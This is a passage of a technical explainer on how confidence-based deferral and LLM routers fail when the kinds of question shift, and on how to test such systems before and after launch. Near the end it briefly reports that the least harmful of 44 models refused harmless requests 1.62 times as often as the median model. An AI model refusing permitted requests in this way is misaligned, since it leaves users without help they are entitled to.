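The results differ partly because Salem and colleagues report the share of trials above the limit, while Bedi and colleagues report the average risk over 100 random splits. On average, all three of Salem's models also stayed under the 10% limit after the mixture shift, with risks of 9.9%, 8.6% and 5.1%. The clear failures that remain are Qwen with the reasoning prompt and the move from easy to hard questions, where the risk was more than twice the limit.

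These two failures differ from the mixture shift in what happened to the meaning of a score. An invented system that accepts answers in three bands shows why this matters:

| Score | Error rate | Share of accepted answers at calibration | Share after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 2% | 60% | 35% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 8% | 25% | 35% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| All accepted answers | | 7% wrong | 11% wrong |

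The shift moves answers towards the lower bands, but the error rate within each band stays the same, so the selective risk can never exceed 25%, the error rate of the worst band. Salem's mixture shift was of this kind when each model's own score defined difficulty, because only the number of questions from each score range changed. The video result is also consistent with this kind of shift, because some answers dropped below the threshold and the rest were about as accurate as before.

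An engineer can prepare for this kind of shift by using Chow's rule, which accepts an answer only if its own chance of being wrong is low enough. The standard procedure limits only the average risk over all accepted answers, so given enough data it would allow the example's threshold of 0.70, even though a quarter of the answers just above it are wrong. Following Chow's rule would raise the threshold to 0.85. This would cut coverage by 15%, but no change in proportions could then push the risk above 8%. The rule needs more labels because the lowest accepted band must pass the Clopper–Pearson test by itself, which takes at least 29 examples from that band for a 10% limit.

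A stricter threshold helps much less when the error rate at a given score changes, and the risk then has no upper limit. The count of Qwen's confident mistakes suggests such a change, and Kamath and colleagues measured one on unfamiliar questions.

The scores alone don't show which kind of shift has happened. Coverage fell by 20 points both when Qwen's risk nearly tripled and when Llama's risk almost halved, and it fell by 10 points in the video test, where the risk hardly moved. An engineer needs labelled answers from the new domain to tell these cases apart.

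## Routers on kinds of question they were not trained on

A router chooses a model before any model has answered, so it can't use a low output probability or disagreement between repeated answers as a warning. It has only the question and a record of how each model did on earlier questions, and that record may contain nothing relevant to a new kind of question.

### How a router predicts each model's success

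Most routers start by turning the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that a text encoder computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The router then estimates two things for each model m on question x. One is the reward r̂(x, m), which is the chance of a right answer when answers are simply right or wrong. The other is the cost ĉ(x, m) in dollars. It picks the model with the highest utility:

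û(x, m) = r̂(x, m) − λ · ĉ(x, m)

The engineer chooses the cost penalty λ. At λ = 10, one extra right answer is worth 10 cents, and at λ = 0 cost doesn't matter.

The simplest way to get the estimates is to average each model's recorded results on similar training questions. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, use the 100 training questions whose embeddings are closest to the new question's. The invented example below uses five neighbours, and the new question is a mathematics problem. The small model costs $0.0002 per question and the large one $0.009, roughly what Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost at the prices in their data if the question and the answer were 500 tokens each.

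| Five nearest training questions | λ | Small model right | Large model right | Small model's utility | Large model's utility | Router picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.71 | Large |
| Mathematics problems | 50 | 2 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.35 | Small |
| Trivia questions | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.71 | Small |

In the last row, the training set contains no mathematics, so the questions in it nearest to the problem are trivia, which both models answer well. The router therefore sends the problem to the small model, which has a 40% chance of solving it, although the large model has an 80% chance. The router's output gives no sign of the mistake, and its estimate of 0.80 is higher than the 0.71 that led to the correct choice in the first row.

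Other routers, several of which Moslem and Kelleher describe, fit a model to the past results. EmbedLLM learns a list of numbers for each language model and uses it to predict whether that model will answer a given question correctly. IRT-Router uses a method from school testing to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. A fitted router may need retraining when a language model is added to the pool, as EmbedLLM does, whereas a lookup needs only the new model's results on the stored questions.

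### Why routing works on familiar benchmarks

Torti and colleagues used two public collections of recorded answers, so they could score any routing decision without running the models again. RouterBench has 34,771 questions from seven benchmarks, with results for 11 models, and SPROUT has 43,887 questions from six benchmarks, with results for 13 models. The models date from 2023 and 2024. They measured the average utility each router achieved, then averaged it over 13 values of the penalty λ from 0 to 500, so the results depend on which values they chose.

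They first tested on a random 30% of each benchmark, so that every kind of test question also appeared in training.

| Method, familiar questions | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| One model for each benchmark | 0.721 | 0.810 |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 0.728 | 0.819 |

Nearest-neighbour routing beat the best single model, but a much cruder rule, which sends each question to the model that did best on that question's benchmark in training, achieved about three quarters of the gain. The two methods chose different models for 30% of the RouterBench questions and 45% of the SPROUT questions, yet the utility of nearest-neighbour routing was less than 0.01 higher.

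This happens because the embeddings group questions by benchmark. On average, 95.5% of a RouterBench question's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own benchmark, as did 97.3% on SPROUT. Random selection would have given about 30% on each. A simple classifier could identify a question's benchmark from its embedding more than 99.9% of the time. On familiar questions, a nearest-neighbour router is therefore mostly recognizing the benchmark, and an engineer can't rely on that after launch.

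### When a whole benchmark is missing from training

Researchers have tested routers on unfamiliar questions since at least 2024, when RouteLLM, as cited by Torti and colleagues, tested them on other benchmarks and other pairs of models. Moslem and Kelleher report that RouteLLM tried four kinds of router, and that adding an AI judge's preference labels to human votes from Chatbot Arena improved them substantially. With these labels, two of the four did very well on MT Bench, a small set of open-ended questions. Chatbot Arena users also ask open-ended questions, so MT Bench is a fairly easy test of transfer. Moslem and Kelleher still list building and evaluating routers that generalize among the open problems.

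Torti and colleagues ran a stricter version, a held-out-family test. For each of the 13 benchmarks, they trained the router on the others and tested it on the one left out. A question's neighbours then came mostly from one other benchmark, which on average supplied 78.4% of them on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT.

Drawing most neighbours from one benchmark would do no harm if that benchmark were a good guide to which models to use. Torti and colleagues checked whether the benchmark that supplied the most neighbours was also the one that best predicted the differences between models on the missing benchmark. Counting each missing benchmark at each of the 13 penalties as one case, the two matched in 7 of 91 cases on RouterBench and 21 of 78 on SPROUT. Picking a benchmark at random would have matched in about 15 cases on RouterBench and 16 on SPROUT. The cases are far from independent, because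 results at nearby penalties are similar, but they give little sign that closeness in meaning identifies a useful guide.

The table shows the utility of several routers on the missing benchmarks. The "text embedding" columns use GTE, an encoder trained to give similar texts similar embeddings. The "hidden states" columns use a language model's internal activations instead.

| Method, missing benchmarks | RouterBench, text embedding | RouterBench, hidden states | SPROUT, text embedding | SPROUT, hidden states |
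|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.6618 | 0.7575 | 0.7575 |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 0.6615 | 0.7007 | 0.7529 | 0.7731 |
| Weighting several benchmarks | 0.7006 | 0.7157 | 0.7603 | 0.7767 |
| ProxRouter's clusters | 0.6764 | 0.6984 | 0.7483 | 0.7764 |
| Ridge regression | 0.6796 | 0.6902 | 0.7674 | 0.7712 |
| Neural network | 0.6755 | 0.6918 | 0.7564 | 0.7667 |

With text embeddings, nearest-neighbour routing lost all of its advantage. It tied with the best single model on RouterBench and did slightly worse on SPROUT. The tie is an average of very different results. At λ = 50, the router beat the best single model by 0.08, and at λ = 100 it lost by 0.09. Torti and colleagues chose the best single model separately at each penalty, using the training benchmarks, so the shift hurt this baseline too.

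### Weighting several benchmarks

One repair is to stop a single benchmark from deciding everything. Torti and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability p(f | x) that question x belongs to each training benchmark f. Their router then averages the benchmarks' results with these probabilities as weights:

û(x, m) = Σ p(f | x) · (r̄(f, m) − λ · c̄(f, m))

Here r̄ and c̄ are model m's average reward and cost on benchmark f. The sum runs over all the training benchmarks.

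Suppose the invented training set also includes coding problems, of which the small model solves 30% and the large one 80%. The classifier scores the new mathematics problem as 60% trivia and 40% coding. The small model's estimated reward is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, and the large model's is 0.80. At λ = 10, the utilities are 0.60 and 0.71, so the router now picks the large model. The nearest-neighbour estimate did not use the coding results, because all five neighbours were trivia questions.

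This method raised utility from 0.6615 to 0.7006 on RouterBench. On SPROUT it beat the best single model by only 0.003, and their confidence intervals overlap. On familiar questions it scored 0.721 on RouterBench and 0.809 on SPROUT, about the same as the one-model-per-benchmark rule and below nearest neighbours. Averaging over whole benchmarks discards differences between questions within each one.

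ProxRouter, a 2025 method, is another way to make routing more robust to unusual tasks. Torti and colleagues say it weights the estimates of each model's performance by proximity and uncertainty. They tested a version that groups the training questions into 32 clusters. With text embeddings, it improved on nearest neighbours by 0.015 on RouterBench but did worse than both nearest neighbours and the best single model on SPROUT. With hidden states, it beat the best single model on both benchmarks.

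### Routing on a language model's hidden states

The larger improvement came from replacing the text embeddings that the router compares. Torti and colleagues ran each question through the first 21 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and used the hidden state of the question's last token instead. The model doesn't have to generate an answer. With this change, nearest-neighbour routing scored 0.7007 on RouterBench and 0.7731 on SPROUT. Every routing rule they tested improved on both collections except a clustering method called Avengers-Pro, which got slightly worse on RouterBench.

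They had chosen layer 21 after exploring RouterBench results, which could have made the method look better than it is. They repeated the test with every layer from 15 to 28, and nearest neighbours did better with each layer than with text embeddings.

With hidden states, as with text embeddings, a question's neighbours came mostly from one benchmark, but often a different one, and usually one with the same answer format. On RouterBench, 99.9% of the neighbours matched the question's format, either multiple-choice or free-form, compared with 76.4% for text embeddings. On SPROUT, 90.2% matched, compared with 58.9%. For example, text embeddings matched the school mathematics problems in GSM8K mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Hidden states matched them mainly with a set of programming tasks and with MT Bench, which require written-out answers, as GSM8K does.

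Format probably matters because it affects cost. Models are billed by the token, and a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, while a worked solution is much longer. A router that learns from multiple-choice neighbours may therefore underestimate what an expensive model will cost on a mathematics problem. The RouterBench results fit this explanation. When Torti and colleagues kept the reward estimates from text embeddings and replaced only the cost estimates with those from hidden states, utility rose from 0.6615 to 0.6965, most of the way to 0.7007. Restricting the text-embedding search to questions with the same format gave 0.6974.

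On SPROUT, restricting the format recovered only about a quarter of the gain, so the explanation is incomplete. Most of the improvement came from better estimates of which models would be right. Torti and colleagues could not identify the other properties of the questions that hidden states capture.

A single benchmark accounts for most of the improvement on each collection. GSM8K makes up about a fifth of RouterBench, and its utility rose from 0.41 to 0.57, which produced almost 90% of the overall gain. OpenHermes, a large set of general instructions, produced about 90% of the gain on SPROUT. Nine other benchmarks also improved, MT Bench the most, but they added little to the averages because each was either small or barely changed. MMLU-Pro stayed level, and MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, got worse by 0.035. The study's statistical intervals cover uncertainty about the questions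 within these 13 benchmarks, so they are little help in predicting results on a new benchmark.

These results are consistent with the earlier finding that probes on hidden states transfer poorly, because the baselines differ. The earlier work compared probes with the answering model's own output probability, which a router doesn't have access to, and text embeddings are a weaker baseline for the hidden states here.

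### Cheaper answers, but not better ones

Almost all of these gains disappear when cost is ignored (λ = 0). In that setting, no router in the held-out test beat the best single model. On RouterBench, several routers matched its score of 0.7921 exactly, presumably because they sent every question to it. On SPROUT, the best single model scored 0.8445, the best router 0.8328, and nearest neighbours with text embeddings 0.8035. The same nearest-neighbour method beat the best single model by 0.023 on the kinds of SPROUT question it was trained on.

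This is strong evidence for using one good model when the goal is the most accurate answers to new kinds of question. Moslem and Kelleher's finding that well-designed routers can beat the strongest model seems to depend on the questions being like those in the training data. Routing can still be worthwhile to save money, since the repaired routers did well at many positive penalties.

There seemed to be plenty of room for improvement, since an ideal router that always picked a model with a right answer would have scored 0.919 on RouterBench and 0.977 on SPROUT at λ = 0. But the recorded data contain only one answer per model for each question, and Torti and colleagues warn that some of the apparent room may be luck. Suppose 11 models each have an independent 50% chance of solving a question. At least one will be right 99.95% of the time, so the ideal router looks nearly perfect, although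 no real router could do better than 50%. Recording several answers from each model would show how much of the gap is real, but it would cost more.

### A hidden-state router on newer models

Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, tested a more elaborate router on a pool that includes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their network, SharedTrunkNet, takes hidden states from an open model and predicts the chance that each of nine models will answer correctly, even when the provider of a model reveals nothing about its internals. The router then picks the model with the highest score:

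s = λ · p̂ − (1 − λ) · C̃

Here p̂ is the predicted chance of a right answer, C̃ is the estimated cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ = 1 means that cost doesn't matter. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so the router uses each model's median answer length in training. On another pool of models, running the open model added less than 1% to the total cost and the delay.

The questions came from three benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a set of coding problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which contains very hard academic questions. On familiar questions, SharedTrunkNet was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, which scored 82.2%. The margin was small partly because all nine models were right on 52.5% of the questions and all wrong on another 12.8%.

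The researchers tested the router under two shifts. In one, they trained it on MMLU-Pro's science and engineering questions and tested it on humanities and social sciences. In the other, they left HLE out of training and tested on it. The changes in the table are relative to the same router trained on all three benchmarks.

| Router | Accuracy on held-out subjects | Change | Accuracy on HLE | Change |
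|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedTrunkNet | 88.2% | −0.74 | 32.9% | −11.43 |
| Separate network for each model | 86.5% | −0.40 | 12.8% | −26.20 |
| One shared network | 87.2% | −1.26 | 30.9% | −12.08 |
| Matrix factorization | 81.9% | −4.11 | 19.0% | −22.61 |
| 25 nearest neighbours | 85.4% | −0.43 | 23.4% | −6.37 |
| GraphRouter | 85.6% | −5.68 | 32.9% | −17.06 |

All the routers except SharedTrunkNet used only features of the text. SharedTrunkNet lost 0.74 points on held-out subjects, which the paper calls the smallest loss of all the routers, but two others lost less. It was still the most accurate of the six after the shift. On HLE it tied with GraphRouter, and nearest neighbours lost the least only because they were already poor before the shift. SharedTrunkNet ranked each model's right answers above its wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.637 on HLE. The text-based routers reached at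 most 0.554, barely above chance.

These results may exaggerate the losses. The paper's standard test split holds 15% of the 14,469 questions, or about 2,170, but the test on held-out subjects used 3,503. If the comparison router trained on the other 85%, at least 1,300 of the test questions were in its training data, which would have inflated its accuracy.

The comparison also leaves out the best single model, so it doesn't show whether routing was worthwhile on either set of unfamiliar questions. Torti and colleagues compared an adapted version of SharedTrunkNet with the best single model on their own 13 benchmarks. The router scored 0.6949 on RouterBench and 0.7829 on SPROUT, ahead of the best single model on both. On SPROUT it was the best router they tested, but it lost to the best single model at λ = 0.

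### A router that always picked the smallest model

A router's accuracy can fall sharply on new kinds of question even if the router learned nothing from its training questions. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) trained routers to choose among four Gemma 4 models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters. They labeled each question with the smallest model whose answer an AI judge had marked as fully correct. They trained on 12,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset and tested on 3,000 more. The router's accuracy was 78.7% on Alpaca and 39.2% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

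A rule that always chose the smallest model would have matched the 78.7%, because that model was the right label for 79.3% of the familiar instructions. Garg and Sagtani tried logistic regression, a small neural network and a fine-tuned language model, and all three scored between 79.27% and 79.40% on the familiar test. When they replaced the features with random numbers, they got 79.30%.

The drop on medical questions also comes from the router's tendency to choose the smallest model. The judge accepted the smallest model's answer to 38.1% of the MedQA questions, and at least one of the four models solved 97%. A router that always chose the smallest model would therefore be right on 38.1/97 = 39.3% of the solvable questions, almost exactly the reported figure. The router's behaviour hardly changed, but the smallest model was good enough for only half as many of the new questions.

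Nearly all the router's errors sent a question to a model that was too weak. Garg and Sagtani count 621 of these and one in the other direction. These 622 errors are 20.7% of 3,000, which matches the error rate on the familiar instructions, so the count probably comes from that test. The bias mattered much more on medical questions, where the largest Gemma model chose the correct option on 83.3% of the MedQA answers that could be scored automatically, compared with 42.9% for the smallest. One question asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy needed. The two largest models got it right, but the smallest answered "rickets", the disease that the supplement prevents.

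Garg and Sagtani suggest giving the rarer labels more weight in training, but their test of this was not encouraging. The reweighted router chose the right model for 47% of the questions that needed the smallest model, 13% and 9% for the middle two, and 55% for the largest. The average of the four is 31%, against 25% for guessing, and overall accuracy fell to 41.6%.

They also suggest detecting medical and other knowledge-heavy questions first and sending them to the 26-billion-parameter model by default. That model answered 84.4% of MedQA correctly, as graded by the judge, and it is about as fast as the 4-billion-parameter one because it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. They didn't test the combined system. A rule like this helps only in domains that the engineer has thought of and the detector recognizes.

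The labels have problems too. The judge, a 26-billion-parameter model, was also one of the four candidates. Compared with the answer keys, it accepted too many answers on some benchmarks and too few on others. On MMLU it accepted 58.3% of the largest model's answers, although 82.1% of those that could be scored against the key were correct. A strict limit on answer length also cut off 57% of the MedQA responses and 65% of the MMLU ones. A router trained on these MMLU labels would underestimate how useful large models are.

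## Testing a deferral system before deployment

A simple test before launch would have shown that the Gemma router did only as well as a rule that always picked the smallest model. The procedure below includes that comparison. The order of the steps matters because an engineer who sees the test results before setting the threshold can tune it to the test, even unintentionally.

1. List the shifts expected in use, such as a harder mix of requests, a new subject, a new group of users, noisier inputs or a new version of the model.
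2. For each shift, set aside a whole benchmark, category, site or time period that resembles it, and keep it out of all training and tuning.
3. Fix the models, prompts, score, threshold and baselines using only the remaining data.
4. Run every model on every held-out example and mark the answers.
5. For each held-out group separately, report coverage, selective risk, deferral rate, the fallback's accuracy and cost.
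6. Compare the system with always using the small model, always using the large one, and deferring at random at the same rate. A router also has to beat the best single model.

### Holding out groups instead of random examples

A random split puts every kind of example in both the training and test sets, so it tests a system only on familiar kinds of input. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) measured how much difference this makes by predicting, from the text of a request, whether each of 44 language models would respond harmfully. It used 393 requests in seven categories from HELM Safety, a public safety benchmark. The predictor's AUROC was 0.856 with a random split and 0.651 when the test categories were missing from training. With the random split, the predictor could learn which category a request belonged to, much as Torti's routers recognised benchmarks.

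*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares 14 models on 294 questions of seven types. Choosing the ideal model for each question would have produced 31 more correct answers than using the best single model, and choosing one model for each question type recovered 19 of those 31.

If the service will only receive the kinds of request it was tuned on, the random split gives the more accurate forecast. Otherwise, the held-out group should match the expected change, so a service whose traffic drifts should be tested on a later period. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) did this for a hospital's language-model assistant in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*. They predicted, before the assistant answered, whether the clinician would give the answer a thumbs-down. They trained the predictor on eight weeks of feedback, set its thresholds on the next four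 weeks and tested it on the following 19 weeks, retraining it each week on the feedback so far.

If the system will move to a new site, the engineer needs to test it on data from another site. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built a system that looks at an ultrasound image and advises a biopsy, advises against one or defers to a radiologist. It defers when its five networks disagree too much or when their average probability of cancer is neither high nor low. They developed it on 5,000 images from the TN5000 dataset, using separate subsets to train the networks, calibrate them and set the thresholds. They then ran it unchanged on 614 images from another dataset, TN3K.

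| Measure | TN5000 | TN3K |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for telling malignant from benign | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31% | 63% |
| Biopsy advice that was right | 95% | 62% |

The 83.7% review rate on TN3K in the paper's abstract comes from a stricter set of thresholds, so comparing it with the 31% on TN5000 would exaggerate the change.

The system's biopsy advice was correct less often on TN3K than on TN5000, partly because of a mixture shift. In TN5000, 71% of the images were malignant, compared with 38% in TN3K. On TN5000, the system advised a biopsy for 80% of malignant nodules and 10% of benign ones. At those rates, about 83% of its biopsy advice on TN3K would have been correct. The actual figure was 62% because the system also behaved differently on TN3K, advising a biopsy for 58% of malignant nodules and 22% of benign ones. An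 engineer can separate the two effects only by reporting results for each kind of case as well as the total.

Each held-out group also has to be large enough to estimate the error rate reliably. On TN3K, the system advised against a biopsy for only six patients' images, all benign. With zero errors in six cases, the true error rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 39% at 95% confidence. Thresholds set on small samples are also unstable. Sadib and colleagues redeveloped the system on five splits of TN5000, setting thresholds on 400 images each time, and the review rate ranged from 23% to 39% even though the dataset stayed the same.

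### Reporting each group against simple alternatives

The invented service shows why the report needs so many numbers. The table gives its results separately for familiar requests and for each of the two new domains from earlier. The accuracies of each model on its own are new figures, also invented. An engineer would measure them by running both models on every test example.

| Measure | Familiar requests | New domain, scores too high | New domain, scores too low |
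|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Selective risk | 7% | 35% | 5% |
| Deferral rate | 20% | 15% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the fallback on deferred requests | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Cost per request | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| **Accuracy of the cascade** | 91% | 68% | 86% |
| Accuracy of the small model alone (cost 1) | 83% | 62% | 82% |
| Accuracy of the large model alone (cost 20) | 93% | 85% | 85% |
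| Accuracy of random deferral at the same rate | 85% | 65% | 85% |

If the system defers a fraction r of requests at random, its expected accuracy is

(1 − r) × small model's accuracy + r × large model's accuracy

On familiar requests, the cascade beats random deferral by 6 points at the same cost, and this gain comes from the confidence score. In the first new domain, it beats random deferral by only 3 points and is 17 points less accurate than the large model. In the second new domain, selective risk is very low, but the cascade costs almost as much as the large model, even though the small model would usually have answered correctly.

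*ConfTriage* (2026) makes two of these comparisons for a language model that judges whether lung nodules are malignant and passes uncertain cases to a specialist image model. At the chosen threshold, the language model kept 76.5% of cases. The combination had a higher F1 score than either model alone, where F1 balances missed cancers against false alarms. *ConfTriage* chose the threshold by trying 51 values and finding where further referrals stopped helping much. An engineer who copies this method should choose the threshold on different cases from those used for the final comparison, or the threshold will look better than it is.

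### What an area under a curve hides

Many papers summarise a confidence score with AUROC or the area under the risk–coverage curve. Both depend only on how the scores are ranked, not on the threshold in use. For example, halving every score in the table of ten invented answers left the curve unchanged but put every answer below the old threshold, so all ten were deferred.

Inflated scores are more dangerous, and they also leave the AUROC unchanged, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. Suppose a new prompt halves the distance between each of the ten scores and 1, so that 0.41 becomes 0.705. All ten answers now clear the threshold of 0.70, and the selective risk rises from 14% to 30%.

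A second problem is that the area averages over thresholds nobody would use. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that the area estimates the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked at random. For the ten answers, the area is 15.3%, the mean of the last column of that table. The area also counts some mistakes repeatedly. Answer 4, the confident mistake, adds to the selective risk at every coverage from 40% to 100% and accounts for 72% of the area. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that selective risk shouldn't be averaged over thresholds at all, and that subtracting the area of a perfect ranking, a common correction, doesn't fully remove the effect of the classifier's overall accuracy.

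Sadib and colleagues found that two scores can differ greatly in area but little in use. On TN5000, a score based on the networks' highest probability had an area of 0.031, compared with 0.045 for their main score, which measures disagreement between the networks. At matching thresholds, however, the highest-probability score sent slightly more images to the radiologist (32% against 31%), and its biopsy advice was right about as often, but it wrongly advised against a biopsy for fewer malignant nodules (0.14% against 0.39%).

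An engineer needs to know the operating point, which *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun et al., 2026) defines as one achievable pair of coverage and risk. The hospital predictor had a moderate AUROC of 0.719 over its 19 test weeks. At the threshold meant for abstaining, it flagged 25 of 427 questions and caught only 22 of the 168 answers that clinicians had rejected (13%). At the threshold meant for showing warnings, it caught 167 of the 168 but flagged 415 of the 427 questions.

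A tester who checks several thresholds on the test data and keeps the best one is choosing with hindsight. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) tests whether a cut-off on a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Gemma 3 12B passed at a cut-off of 95, although its AUROC was only 0.505, where 0.5 is chance level. The paper recommends choosing a single cut-off in advance, ideally the threshold planned for deployment, because trying six gives a useless score more chances to pass.

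*SIEVES* (2026) tests selective prediction in visual question answering on five unfamiliar benchmarks, including aerial images and photographs taken by blind users. It reports coverage at seven levels of risk from 1% to 30%, which is more informative than a single area under the risk-coverage curve. These figures predict performance in deployment only if the threshold for each risk level was chosen on separate data. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, compares the area under the curve with that of random rejection. It also reports the risk and coverage on held-out data for a threshold fixed beforehand. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods by their risk at the same coverage.

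### Choosing the best single model with hindsight

The engineer also needs to choose the baseline model before the test. Suppose five models each have a true accuracy of 70%, and an engineer tests them on 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will average about 75%. Using that score as the baseline for a router would set the baseline about 5 points too high.

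Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, show that choosing the baseline on the test questions also makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. On 300 science questions, the best of eight small models scored 87.3%, and an ideal router would have scored 97.0%. The ordinary 95% interval for that 9.7-point gap was 6.6 to 13.6 points. Accounting for the selection of the best of eight models widened it to 1.6 to 18.1 points. To avoid this problem, they chose the baseline, thresholds and routers on half of each dataset and evaluated them once on the other half. The best router then gained 1.4 to 2.6 points over the baseline on four datasets, but after correcting for the number of policies they tried, they could not rule out zero gain. They split the data randomly, so the results are little evidence of how routers perform on new kinds of question.

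*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a major routing benchmark, compares ten routing methods with the model that has the highest average accuracy "across all datasets in hindsight". Several routers, including a commercial one, did not reliably beat that model. Choosing the model in hindsight favours it over the routers. When cost matters, the benchmark also chooses each router's setting from its evaluation results, which favours the router. These two biases may not cancel out.

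Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much the hindsight baseline gains when the kinds of request change. Their routers choose the model least likely to respond harmfully, so they compared harm rates, meaning the share of requests that get a harmful response. They drew 200 random pools of models from the 44 in the safety benchmark and held out whole categories of requests in turn. The table gives average harm rates, and its last row uses all 44 models.

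| Models in the pool | Best single model, chosen on the test data | Router | Best single model, chosen on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.187 | 0.223 | 0.230 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.181 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.139 | 0.162 |
| 44 | 0.000 | 0.082 | 0.113 |

With five models, the router gave 139 harmful responses per 1,000 requests. It looks like a failure compared with the hindsight baseline, which gave 65, but an improvement over the model an engineer would actually have chosen before launch, which gave 162. With all 44 models, every held-out group had at least one model that gave no harmful responses, so no router could have beaten the hindsight baseline.

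In a separate comparison of the two kinds of split, using the test labels to choose the baseline model lowered its harm rate by 0.003 to 0.030 with random splits, depending on the size of the pool, and by 0.045 to 0.113 with categories held out. The safest model in training is usually about the safest in a random test split too, but a different model may be safest in a new category.

The router's advantage over the honest baseline is not evidence that choosing a model for each request works. The router combined two estimates of the harm a model would do:

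score = w × prediction for this request + (1 − w) × average prediction for the model

Fitting the weight w on training data gave w = 0 every time, with pools of three, five or 44 models. With w = 0, the router sends every request to the model with the lowest average prediction. In 82% to 91% of cases, depending on pool size, the router used the same model as the honest baseline for every held-out request, so the median difference between them was zero. The average gain came from the remaining cases, where the router nearly always used a different fixed model that did better. With random splits, the router did choose between models, and it beat even the hindsight baseline.

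The size of the effect depends heavily on the benchmark. Bhatti and Vaddina tested seven sets of safety data, and the effect passed their preset statistical test on three. In *LLMRouterBench*'s results with its full pool of 20 models, hindsight made no difference with either kind of split. In the HELM data, 100 of the 393 requests concern copyright, and with two models in the pool, removing them cut the difference between held-out and random splits from 0.041 to 0.011. The 0.113 for the full pool counts a response as harmful if either of two AI judges rated it so, and with the GPT judge alone the figure was 0.012. The direction is more certain than the size, since a baseline chosen on the test data can never do worse there than one chosen elsewhere.

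They advise naming the held-out groups, fixing the baseline using training data, and reporting the hindsight baseline only as a reference. They also recommend publishing the result for every request so that others can recompute both baselines. The baseline needs more than one measure, because the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, and a comparison of harm rates alone would miss this.

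### Which shifts are realistic

Holding out a whole benchmark is a severe test, because the subject, format, difficulty and marking can all change at once. Live traffic may change in only one of these ways, or in several more slowly. An engineer can forecast these milder changes by applying the mixture-shift formulas to the results for separate groups. In the invented service, if the first new domain made up 10% of traffic, coverage would stay at about 80% and selective risk would rise from 7% to 10%. If the limit on selective risk were 10%, the engineer would know to act before the domain reached that share of traffic.

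The forecast assumes that requests in each group behave as they did in the test, and the chosen groups may leave out an important factor. In the hospital study, the user's department was a better single predictor of rejection than the text of the question. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. A test that held out medical subjects but did not account for who was asking would have missed this difference.

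Live data also has gaps. Clinicians rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%, and nurses rated answers far more often than resident doctors did. Unell and colleagues also kept only the first question of each conversation, so the test doesn't cover follow-up questions. Their labels record whether the clinician disliked an answer, and a clinician can reject a correct answer or approve a wrong one.

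Past decisions can also determine which cases have labels. If doctors check only the cases that a system defers, the engineer has no labels for the accepted ones. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) presents a method for estimating a model's error in a new setting before deployment when the inputs have changed and past decisions determined which cases got labels. On intensive-care records, its estimate was closer to the true error than those from methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. The method requires that past decisions depended only on recorded features. It also can't help with a kind of patient who never appears in the labelled records, and a held-out benchmark has the same limit with a kind of request that nobody thought to include.

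## Detecting the failure in a running system

A test before launch covers only the shifts that the engineer thought of, so a running system needs its own checks. Tracking the deferral rate takes no extra work, because the system already records it. Comparing current scores or inputs with those in the calibration set takes only computation. Labeling takes the most work, because someone has to decide whether each answer is right, but it is the only one of these checks that measures errors directly.

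### Counting deferrals

Coverage varies from one batch of requests to the next even when nothing has changed. If the true coverage is c, the standard error over n requests is

√(c(1 − c)/n)

For the invented service, with 80% coverage and 1,000 requests, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points. The mixture shift cuts coverage to 60%, a fall of almost 16 standard errors, which any sensible alarm would catch. In the dangerous case, half the traffic comes from a new domain with inflated scores, and coverage moves only from 80% to 82.5%. Chance alone produces a change that large, about two standard errors, in roughly one batch in twenty. An alarm that looks only for falling coverage would miss it entirely, because coverage rises.

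With 10,000 requests, the standard error shrinks to 0.4 points, and the same rise becomes more than six standard errors. But a batch that large will also reveal harmless differences, such as those between weekdays and weekends. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. The largest change in the invented service, a fall of 28 standard errors, comes from the new domain with scores that are too low, where selective risk hardly changes.

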